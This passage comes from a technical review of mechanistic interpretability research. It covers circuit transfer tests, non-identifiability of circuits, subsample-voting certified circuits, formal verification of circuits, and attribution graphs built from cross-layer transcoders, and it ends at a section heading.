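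Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested "band-specific" edges, which they define as edges found in only one condition. They report that adding these to the edges shared by all conditions helped the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as the condition the edges came from. But in all five models, the gain equals the whole difference between the shared edges and the full circuit, so the added set probably included all the remaining edges in the circuit. If so, this result repeats the transfer result in the table and is not separate evidence.

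The transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It found an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. The researchers attribute this to resample ablation, since the advantage disappeared under zero ablation and was not significant under mean ablation. This explanation is not fully convincing because, in the three largest models, zero ablation left almost no accuracy to compare, and the estimated advantage was larger under mean ablation than under resample ablation, at 4.8 to 6.9 points, though too uncertain to be significant. There may still be a small real difference between bands.

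Performance across bands was also asymmetric, which the averages do not show. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. This would explain the asymmetry without a second mechanism, but it also means that a common-word circuit cannot always replace a rare-word one.

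For the interchange test, they swapped the residual stream at the final token position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the donor prompt at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. These figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models. By then the stream at that position already holds the answer, so the swap would transfer it however the model had computed it. The result shows that the models represent the answer in the same form for common and rare words, but it provides little evidence about the earlier steps.

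To check that their methods could detect two mechanisms, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to either find a word's earlier occurrence and copy the word after it, or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads from the last three layers impaired only copying, and removing the MLPs from those layers impaired only the memorised answers.

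In those six models, circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211 and averaged only 58% accuracy on each other's prompts. The methods can therefore detect a difference as large as that between attention and MLPs, but these results do not show that they could distinguish two similar ways of copying in a pretrained model.

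A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered about all of the circuits' accuracy. Only Pythia-410M had a significant own-band advantage, of 1.9 points.

### Whole nodes or single edges

These comparisons kept only the edges that ACDC had selected, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call edge-level evaluation. Source-level evaluation instead keeps all of a node's outgoing edges if at least one of them is in the circuit. For example, if a circuit includes three of the 200 edges that leave an attention head, source-level evaluation also keeps the other 197, which edge-level evaluation ablates.

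A source-level score depends only on which nodes in the circuit have outgoing edges. Two circuits with the same source nodes get the same score even if they have no edges in common, so the score cannot show whether the choice of edges matters.

Source-level evaluation can also make an incomplete circuit look faithful. The researchers tested the edges shared by all five conditions with both edge-level and source-level evaluation. Source-level evaluation raised their accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B, from about 12% to about 97%. A full circuit from Pythia-1.4B already has an edge-level accuracy of about 88%, so its accuracy cannot rise as much. Source-level evaluation is still reasonable if the analyst claims only that certain nodes matter.

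Coarse units can also make circuits for different tasks look alike. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and science questions. The nodes were heads and MLPs, and the search method was EAP-IG. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, and the circuits mostly contained the same MLPs. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, whereas the circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. A high overlap may therefore reflect a shared search method and a few general-purpose MLPs. A transfer test is more convincing if the same circuit fails on an unrelated task.

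When the nodes were individual neurons, removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another task's circuit. But these circuits varied greatly between prompts. With EAP-IG, neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts made up a median of only 3.9% of each prompt's circuit.

### Circuits that merge mechanisms

A circuit can also transfer well because it contains more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrates this by mixing addition and entity binding tasks in one dataset. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in a given box. The table shows the faithfulness of circuits that contain 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

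| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits each fail on the other task's prompts, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Its faithfulness therefore doesn't reveal that it combines two mechanisms. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

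The researchers then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. For example, a circuit that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct uses to retrieve the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

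The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret because one variant may need everything the other needs and more. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instance, a circuit for adding three numbers also handled two, but the reverse failed. The count of failures may also be too high, because the researchers counted any shortfall larger than the chance variation between test prompts, without allowing for variation between repeated searches.

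Overlap predicted transfer poorly here too. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way.

These results are consistent with the frequency-band study. The task closest to its copying task was completing repeated sequences, and all nine pairs for that task transferred in both directions. The seven pairs that failed in both directions came from the indirect-object and entity-binding tasks, where the variants changed the prompt's structure as well as its words.

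The proposed remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, groups the prompts before searching:

1. Score every edge separately on each prompt.
2. Mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score on that prompt.
3. Compress these marks into 20 numbers per prompt and cluster the prompts.
4. Search for a circuit in each cluster with any existing method.

This clustering separated different tasks perfectly in all three mixed datasets. In the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred, it put most prompts into clusters dominated by one variant. The resulting circuits clearly specialised in different variants in four of those seven pairs, compared with two pairs for circuits from random groups. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also set the number of clusters to the known number of variants, which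 an analyst with unlabelled prompts could not do. These results support treating the clusters only as hypotheses to test, as the researchers do.

### Families of prompts

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses ACC++, the single-pass method that follows paths through attention, to trace a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, one for prompts that name the giver first and one for prompts that name the receiver first. Sentence wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, wording mattered more, and the circuits formed a larger number of small clusters.

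ACC++ also identifies the signals that make a head attend to a token. These signals are the parts of earlier components' outputs that lie along particular directions. In GPT-2 small, head 9.9 copies the receiver's name to the output in both clusters, but the signals it receives differ between them. When the receiver comes second, four earlier heads mark the name with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the receiver comes first, the signals are vaguer cues about parallel or repeated structure.

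Two circuits can therefore share an important component and still work differently. An edge-level transfer test could miss this difference because it keeps or ablates an edge regardless of what the edge carries. The evidence is limited because ACC++ does not trace what causes an MLP to produce a signal, and Franco and colleagues regard the written descriptions as suggestive. By their criterion, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, compared with 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

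### How many circuits can explain one network

In very small networks, researchers can check every possible circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) did this for networks trained on simple logical functions. In one network trained on exclusive-or, which has only four possible inputs, it found 85 different circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 interpretations, which are ways to read its neurons as logical operations, giving over 45,000 combinations of circuit and interpretation.

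Looking in the network for a proposed algorithm did not give a unique explanation either, because several algorithms fitted the same network. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the available data cannot determine a single value for it, and Méloux and colleagues apply the term to explanations of neural networks. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also reports that wider layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with having a unique circuit.

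Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for alternatives to one they have found. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) learned a mask for one circuit and then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two. Each circuit gave the right name on every test prompt when the researchers set everything outside it to zero. Across 20 such searches, the circuits used 7,382 different edges, of which only 11 were common to all the circuits.

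These circuits are less independent than their overlap suggests, because the 11 edges they share were enough to produce the right name more than 90% of the time. Three of those edges alone gave 86.7% accuracy. When Chen and colleagues removed those three from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, about the same as guessing between the two names. When they barred the search from using the three edges, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%.

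They argue that even these three edges are not essential. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. They also found good circuits without any of the three when they searched separately on prompts that name the giver first and prompts that name the receiver first. This fits the two families that Franco and colleagues found, and suggests that part of the apparent core came from requiring one circuit to handle both kinds of prompt.

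Chen and colleagues also argue that the alternative circuits are all active during normal operation, unlike backup heads, but their removal test makes this doubtful. Removing the first circuit takes out only 96 of the second circuit's edges, yet accuracy falls to 46%. The full second circuit works when the rest of the model is set to zero, but it fails without those 96 edges when the model's other remaining edges are active. Either the shared edges are crucial or the other edges interfere. The three-edge circuit raises a similar doubt because Wang and colleagues found that its only attention head, 10.7, makes the right answer less likely in the intact model.

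### Whether a circuit has to be unique

The case against circuit claims is that passing the usual tests does not single out one explanation. If 85 circuits reproduce the same behaviour perfectly, a perfect score is no reason to prefer any one of them. They may also differ in which components they show to be important, and therefore in what they predict would happen if someone edited the network. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe the mistake as treating validation as identification. Neither their audit of ten interpretability papers nor a second audit of 30 found a section on the assumptions needed to identify a cause. They want researchers to state those assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed.

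One pragmatic reply is that an explanation can be useful if people can use it to predict and change the model's behaviour, even if other explanations work equally well. Méloux and colleagues discuss this position but do not treat it as the only reasonable one. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that circuits remain meaningful and causally relevant, but that each is one of many possible ways to perform a task.

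Another reply is that different circuits may share the parts that matter. The frequency-band study supports this, since the edges found in most conditions accounted for nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in the larger models. Researchers may also be able to compare explanations without first choosing a single correct one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines the related problem of determining whether two models share a common interpretation.

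How much non-identifiability matters depends on the claim. A set of edges can be enough to produce a behaviour under a stated ablation even if other sets are too. But the claim that the model computes the answer in one particular way and no other requires the set to be unique, which faithfulness cannot establish.

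## Building stability into the result

Rerunning a circuit search on resampled prompts measures how unstable the circuit is. An analyst can also use the reruns to build a stable circuit by keeping only the components that the search finds nearly every time. *Certified Circuits* does this and calculates how many examples someone could change without altering the result. Formal verification instead proves that a circuit matches the full network for every input in a stated range.

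### Voting over subsamples

The voting method works with any search that takes a dataset and returns a set of nodes or edges:

1. Delete each example at random with probability p and run the search on the rest. Repeat this 1,000 times.
2. Count how many of the 1,000 circuits contain each component.
3. Include a component if its share of the circuits is reliably above a threshold τ, such as 0.95, and exclude it if the share is reliably below 1 − τ. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves the component out of the circuit.

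"Reliably" means that the share passes a statistical test, since 1,000 subsamples only estimate the true share. The test allows for the number of components and keeps the chance of even one wrong decision below 0.1%. Here is an example with τ = 0.95:

| Edge | Circuits that contain it | Decision | Simple majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 998 | Include | Include |
| B | 960 | Abstain | Include |
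| C | 520 | Abstain | Include |
| D | 3 | Exclude | Exclude |

Edge B appears in 96% of the circuits, but an edge with a true share of exactly 95% would reach 96% or more about 8% of the time, so the method abstains.

This method runs one search on different data and combines the results. The ensembles in the BlackboxNLP competition instead combined different search methods on the same data. *CIRCUS* (2026) votes over pruning thresholds, without a formal guarantee.

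### How many changes the vote survives

An edit adds, removes or replaces one example. The certified radius r is the number of edits that the vote can withstand:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

To see why, suppose that someone edits r examples. A random subsample leaves out all of them with probability pʳ, and in that case the edits make no difference to the search. A component's share can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If it starts above τ, it keeps its majority as long as

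τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5

Solving this for r gives the formula. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, one edit can lower the share by at most 0.4, from 0.95 to 0.55. Two edits could lower it by 0.64, to 0.31, so the radius is 1.

The theorem in *Certified Circuits* states that the certified circuit stays the same after up to r edits, but the proof shows only that each certified component keeps its majority. This means that up to r edits cannot turn a certified inclusion into a certified exclusion, or the reverse, but they can still change the circuit. Suppose a search always includes a certain edge unless one unusual prompt is in the data. If someone adds that prompt and it survives in 40% of the subsamples, the edge's share falls from 100% to 60%. The edge still has a majority, but a rerun with τ = 0.95 would abstain on it, and it would drop out of the circuit.

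The radius can also be small compared with ordinary sampling variation. The main image experiments use a radius of 1, with 50 images per class, whereas a bootstrap resample leaves out about 37 of every 100 prompts and a new dataset replaces all of them.

A higher p gives a larger radius but leaves the search with less data. The language experiments use 100 prompts per task and report radii of 8 to 59. For the indirect-object task, the radius is 8 or 9, with about five prompts in each subsample. A harder indirect-object task and the greater-than task have radii of 42 to 59, but they use p = 0.99, which leaves one prompt on average. If prompts are deleted independently, about 37% of those subsamples would be empty. An edge could then reach a share of 85% or more only if the search also returned it for an empty dataset, so these larger radii are weak evidence about the task.

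### Smaller and more accurate circuits

The experiments covered three image classifiers (ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16) and GPT-2 small. For the image classifiers, each of 100 ImageNet classes had its own circuit, made of channels. For GPT-2 small, the circuits were made of edges and the search method was EAP-IG. The table compares ordinary and certified circuits at the size where each was most accurate. Its image results are for ResNet-101. ImageNet-A is a set of photos chosen because they fool classifiers.

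| Test | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, certified | Size, ordinary | Size, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| Indirect objects | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| Harder indirect objects, with distracting text | 85% | 91% | 30% | 30% |
| Greater-than | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% |

The image accuracies are less impressive than they look. The full ResNet-101 scores 78% on ImageNet and only 7% on ImageNet-A, so the circuits are far more accurate than the network they are meant to explain. Each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always predicted "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. The gains were also much smaller for ViT-B/16, where the best accuracies of the two kinds of circuit differed by at most about two percentage points.

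The language results are more convincing because the certified circuits had 58% fewer edges on the indirect-object task and 75% fewer on the greater-than task, with no loss of accuracy. Some of this advantage may come from tuning, since the reported results use the best of nine combinations of p and τ for each test.

Averaging over many runs explains only part of the improvement. On the image tests, a simple majority vote over the same subsamples beat a single search, but the stricter threshold did better than both. For the class "digital watch", the method abstained on channels that respond to hands and wrists, which appear in only some of the photos. If every photo had shown a wrist, those channels might well have passed the vote.

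Stability under edits doesn't show that the dataset represents the concept. Prompts that all share one template can give a very stable circuit that fails on other templates. The guarantee applies to one model, one search procedure and datasets within r edits of the original.

The extra computation can be small. On ResNet-101, one ordinary search took 1.0 second. The certified version took only 2.4 seconds because it scored each image once and reused the scores in all 1,000 subsamples. Without this reuse, it took about 17 minutes. EAP-IG also scores prompts separately, so it can reuse scores in the same way. ACDC can't, because each removal depends on the previous ones. Running 1,000 ACDC searches in sequence would take between 22 hours and 146 days at the speeds Bayat Makou and colleagues reported for the Pythia models.

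### Proofs over continuous ranges

Voting protects against changes in the dataset, but the resulting circuit may still disagree with the model on a slightly different input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, address this with a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network's output stays within given limits for every input in a continuous range. They define two guarantees:

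- **Input robustness:** for every input within a distance ε of the chosen examples, the circuit's output is within δ of the full network's. Everything outside the circuit has a fixed value, such as zero.
- **Patching robustness:** on the chosen examples themselves, the circuit's output stays within δ of the full network's when the activations outside the circuit take any values that the network would produce for inputs in a stated range.

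The check for input robustness joins the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. For patching robustness, the full network receives the varying input and passes its activations to the positions outside the circuit, while the circuit receives the fixed example.

The search works backwards from the output, as ACDC does, and removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still meets the guarantee. Hadad and colleagues compared this search with one that checked agreement only on the chosen examples, usually three images at a time. Both searches set everything outside the circuit to zero. The table shows the results for input robustness in four small image networks.

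| Network | Components | Circuit size, examples only | Share that passed verification | Circuit size, verified search | Time, verified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

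All the circuits from the verified search pass by construction, and they are only slightly larger. The comparison shows that agreement on a few images does not guarantee agreement on nearby ones, but it leaves open whether verification is the only remedy, because the simpler search never tested nearby images.

Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed the test for patching robustness. The verified search took up to 90 minutes per circuit. On CIFAR-10 its circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters, so they explain little about which parts of the network matter. Hadad and colleagues excluded 31% of the CIFAR-10 cases from the pass rates because the verifier ran out of time.

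A wider range makes the guarantee stronger but the circuit larger. When ε rose from 0.01 to 0.05 on MNIST, the average verified circuit grew from 16 neurons to 29, nearly the whole network. Even at the wider range, the guarantee covers only small changes to the chosen images and a stated difference in the output, so it does not extend to other images of the same digit.

### Four grades of minimality

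A verified circuit may still contain components that it doesn't need. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0

The network combines all six components with exclusive-or (⊕). Equal values cancel out, so the output is x₂. A circuit passes if it also outputs x₂ for every input.

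| Grade | Requirement for a passing circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components makes it fail | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component makes it fail | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components makes it fail | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No passing circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ is not subset-minimal, because removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which passes on its own. A search that removes one component at a time can get stuck at such a circuit.

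If the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail, a single pass through the components is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit, one that contains no smaller passing circuit. Suppose the search ended with a circuit C that did contain a smaller passing circuit. When the search tried to remove a component of C that the smaller circuit lacks, everything in the smaller circuit was still present. The test would therefore have passed, and the search would have removed the component, so it could not be in C.

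Common faithfulness tests are not monotonic. In the example, v₁ passes alone but fails when v₂ is added. Hadad and colleagues prove that a test requiring both input and patching robustness is monotonic under two conditions. The range used for patching must include the whole input range, and any combination of activations taken from different inputs in the patching range must also be possible for a single input in that range. Adding a component to the circuit replaces its patched value with its value on the actual input. Under these conditions, the smaller circuit has already passed with that value among the possible patches, so there are no new cases to test.

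The second condition is hard to meet because activations within a network depend on one another. A neuron's value for one image may never occur together with another neuron's value for a different image. The experiments patch with activations from one input at a time, which does not ensure that the condition holds. The claim of subset minimality depends on this condition, but their robustness guarantees do not.

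Finding the smallest circuit takes more work. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal makes the full network fail the test. If the test is monotonic, every passing circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. For example, if the blocking sets are {A, B} and {B, C}, the smallest passing circuit is B alone. Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons in the MNIST network, which took thousands of verifier queries per image. These sets give a lower bound on circuit size, and in some runs the ordinary search had already found a circuit of that size.

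### How far verification is from large language models

The vote should extend to larger language models because it needs only a search that can run on the model, although GPT-2 small is the largest one tested so far. Verification is much further from working at that scale. In the input-robustness experiments, it took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long as checking the examples alone, on networks with at most 72 components. Those experiments limited each query to 45 seconds. With the same limit and one query per edge, one pass through GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges would take up to 17 days, and each query would be much harder than on the smaller networks.

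Some researchers have verified narrower claims about language models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) test whether an attention head keeps its strongest attention on the same token when every number in the prompt's token vectors can change slightly. They examined two heads in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues had identified as detecting repeated names. For changes of up to 0.0005 to each number, they certified one head on all 60 prompts and the other on only one prompt. Even changes two to four times as large would span 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the guarantee does not cover replacing a single word.

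Computing time also rises steeply with model size. A test in the second layer took about 22 seconds per sample in GPT-2 small and about 2,700 seconds in GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. In the larger model, the method certified 41% of cases, although a search for counterexamples found none in 91%. Beyond the first layer, the method estimates the approximation error from samples and multiplies it by a safety factor, so these results are weaker than a full proof.

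Another option is to change the model until it is easy to verify. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, did this with a GPT-2-sized model by simplifying its attention and activation functions, removing layer normalisation and replacing some attention heads with short programs. In the modified model, a three-edge circuit for closing quotation marks passed every check on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. The checks included whether the circuit chose the right mark, whether each edge was needed on at least one prompt, and whether the result held under small changes to the final residual stream. The solver also found a counterexample outside those prompts. For a similar task with brackets, the only exact circuit kept all 144 attention heads. The quotation-mark proof applies only to the modified model on the tested prompts, and doesn't show how the original model closes quotation marks.

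Verification is even harder when the circuit's nodes are learned features, because an SAE or transcoder only approximates the model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound this approximation error one layer at a time for inputs with some words replaced by synonyms. For an SAE in GPT-2, they could prove that only two or three of the 20 most active features would remain in the top 20. Retraining the SAE to be easier to verify reduced the bound on its error by about 90% but barely increased the number of features retained. Part of the instability may come from GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time.

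## Tracing feature-level circuits in larger models

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds circuits from features, which are finer units than attention heads and MLPs. It studies an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Its attribution graphs show how the features active on one prompt contributed to one output token. The method doesn't need corrupted prompts, but the graph's accuracy depends on how well a trained dictionary approximates the model.

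### Replacing the MLPs

The first step is to train transcoders for every MLP layer. An ordinary transcoder feature helps to rebuild the output of only one MLP, but in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), it also helps to rebuild the outputs of all later MLPs:

ŷₗ = Σ Dₖₗ · zₖ, summed over layers k ≤ l

Here ŷₗ is the reconstructed output of the MLP in layer l, zₖ holds the activations of the features in layer k, and Dₖₗ is the decoder matrix from layer k to layer l. Models often repeat the same information in successive layers, and one CLT feature can replace the whole chain of repeated features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The CLT reduced these to features in the first layer.

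Substituting the CLT for the MLPs gives a replacement model that is a rough copy of the original. With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt, with two further changes:

1. They add an error term at every layer and token position, equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the CLT's reconstruction.
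2. They freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each head draws on each token, and the denominators in layer normalisation. Both keep their values from the original run.

The local replacement model then gives exactly the original output by construction, since the error terms would make the outputs match even if the dictionary were useless.

### The influence of one feature on another

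With these values frozen, the effect of one feature on the input of another is linear. For two features at the same token position, the part that travels straight through the residual stream is

direct influence = a × (d · e)

where a is the source feature's activation, d is its decoder vector and e is the target feature's encoder vector. For a CLT feature, d is the sum of what it writes at all layers before the target reads. Attention heads add further paths, so the full edge weight is

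A = a × Σ dₗᵀ Jₗ e

where dₗ is what the source writes at layer l, and Jₗ is the linear map that carries it to the target through residual connections and frozen attention heads.

Suppose a is 4 and d · e is 0.5, so the direct path contributes 2. A head puts 25% of its attention on this token, and its matrices turn d into a vector whose dot product with e is −0.8. This path contributes 4 × 0.25 × (−0.8) = −0.8, so the edge weight is 1.2. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation threshold. *Circuit Tracing* computes the edge weights with one backward pass per target node, so the compute required grows with the number of active features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out that the values are exact only if attention and normalisation stay unchanged.

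The product d · e is the same for every prompt, but reading a general circuit from the weights alone can be misleading, because many features with strong connections never activate together. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, Ameisen and colleagues found that this was true of the features connected by a significant share of even the largest positive weights. A feature-description method called WeightLens also starts from the weights.

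### Pruning and scoring the graph

The nodes of an attribution graph are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the error terms and the output logits. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to keep only the nodes that matter most for the output. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If Â is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

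B = Â + Â² + Â³ + … = (I − Â)⁻¹ − I

By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

Two scores measure how much of the computation the features explain. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, give the formulas:

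replacement = Σ B(output, e), summed over the token embeddings e

completeness = Σ B(output, v) · f(v) / Σ B(output, v), summed over the features and the output

Here f(v) is the share of node v's input that doesn't come from error terms, and the output has a weight of 1. Replacement is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt rather than at an error term. Completeness gives partial credit for nodes that the features mostly explain.

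For example, suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error term, and the feature gets half of its input from the prompt and half from another error term. The replacement score is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8, or about 0.67.

On one prompt in the 18-layer model, a CLT graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. A graph from per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features scored 0.37 and 0.78. Pruning lowers the scores because the removed nodes then count as errors. For an acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report:

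| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The type of CLT also affects the scores. Zhuo and colleagues trained four CLTs on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, and averaged the scores over 100 prompts. The CLTs had the same number of features but used different rules for which ones are active.

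| How the CLT limits active features | Active per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned threshold for each feature | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Fixed number in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Fixed total for a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Fixed total over all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The first CLT had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths around the error terms. A graph can therefore score better just by having more nodes to interpret. In the extreme case, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that using all MLP neurons as nodes gives a perfect replacement score, since there is no reconstruction error.

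That paper also compared neurons with transcoders at equal numbers of active units, on 30 prompts. In the practical range of 10 to 100 active units, transcoders from the public Gemma Scope collection scored higher than neurons, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of features did not. Ameisen and colleagues found that both of their transcoder types clearly beat neurons. The two comparisons used different models and ways of selecting neurons, so the advantage of transcoders may not hold for every dictionary.

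### Checking the graph by intervention

A high score shows that influence in the local replacement model runs through features, but the original model may work differently. To check, Ameisen and colleagues change features in the original model and compare the effects with the graph.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph for "36+59=" has separate paths for the approximate size of the sum and for its last digit. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so the graph only partly explains the last digit.

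Such tests are fairly lenient. The researchers usually set features to the negative of their original value instead of zero, and chose the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect. They also kept attention frozen, which makes a direct edge almost certain to pass, because the test repeats the linear calculation that produced it. Only effects that run through several features can show that the graph is wrong.

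Broader checks gave mixed results. On 20 prompts in the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between these changes and the graph's influence values was 0.72. They also applied the same intervention to the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the two models diverged further with each layer, so a single step in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of steps.

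*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* directly tested a chain of features in open Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest of these models continues with "an", and its graph contains planning features for "accountant", which activate other features that promote "a" or "an". Ablating the planning features made the model less likely to give "an" where it was correct. The effects were much weaker when the researchers changed the planning features but held all other features fixed, as expected if part of the influence passes through the intermediate features.

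### What frozen attention and error terms hide

Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why a head moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but omits the important step, in which a head attends to that word because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

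The indirect-object task would probably have the same problem. Much of the circuit in GPT-2 small works by steering attention away from the repeated name, and a graph with fixed attention patterns would not explain how that happens.

One extension adds interpretable attention units as nodes and traces which features made them attend to a token. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and attribution graphs, can generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

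Error terms hide whatever the dictionary failed to learn. They have no incoming edges, so tracing stops there. When Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling of a malware request to Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The researchers could see the features behind the refusal but could not trace what had activated them. Dictionaries tend to do worst on unusual text like this, which is also where explaining a safety-relevant behaviour may be most useful.

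The graph also omits inactive features, although the fact that they are inactive can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. To explain why the model answered a question, an analyst has to know that these features would otherwise have been active. Comparing the prompt with one about an unknown person can reveal them, but only if the analyst already suspects where to look.

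### Different dictionaries, different graphs

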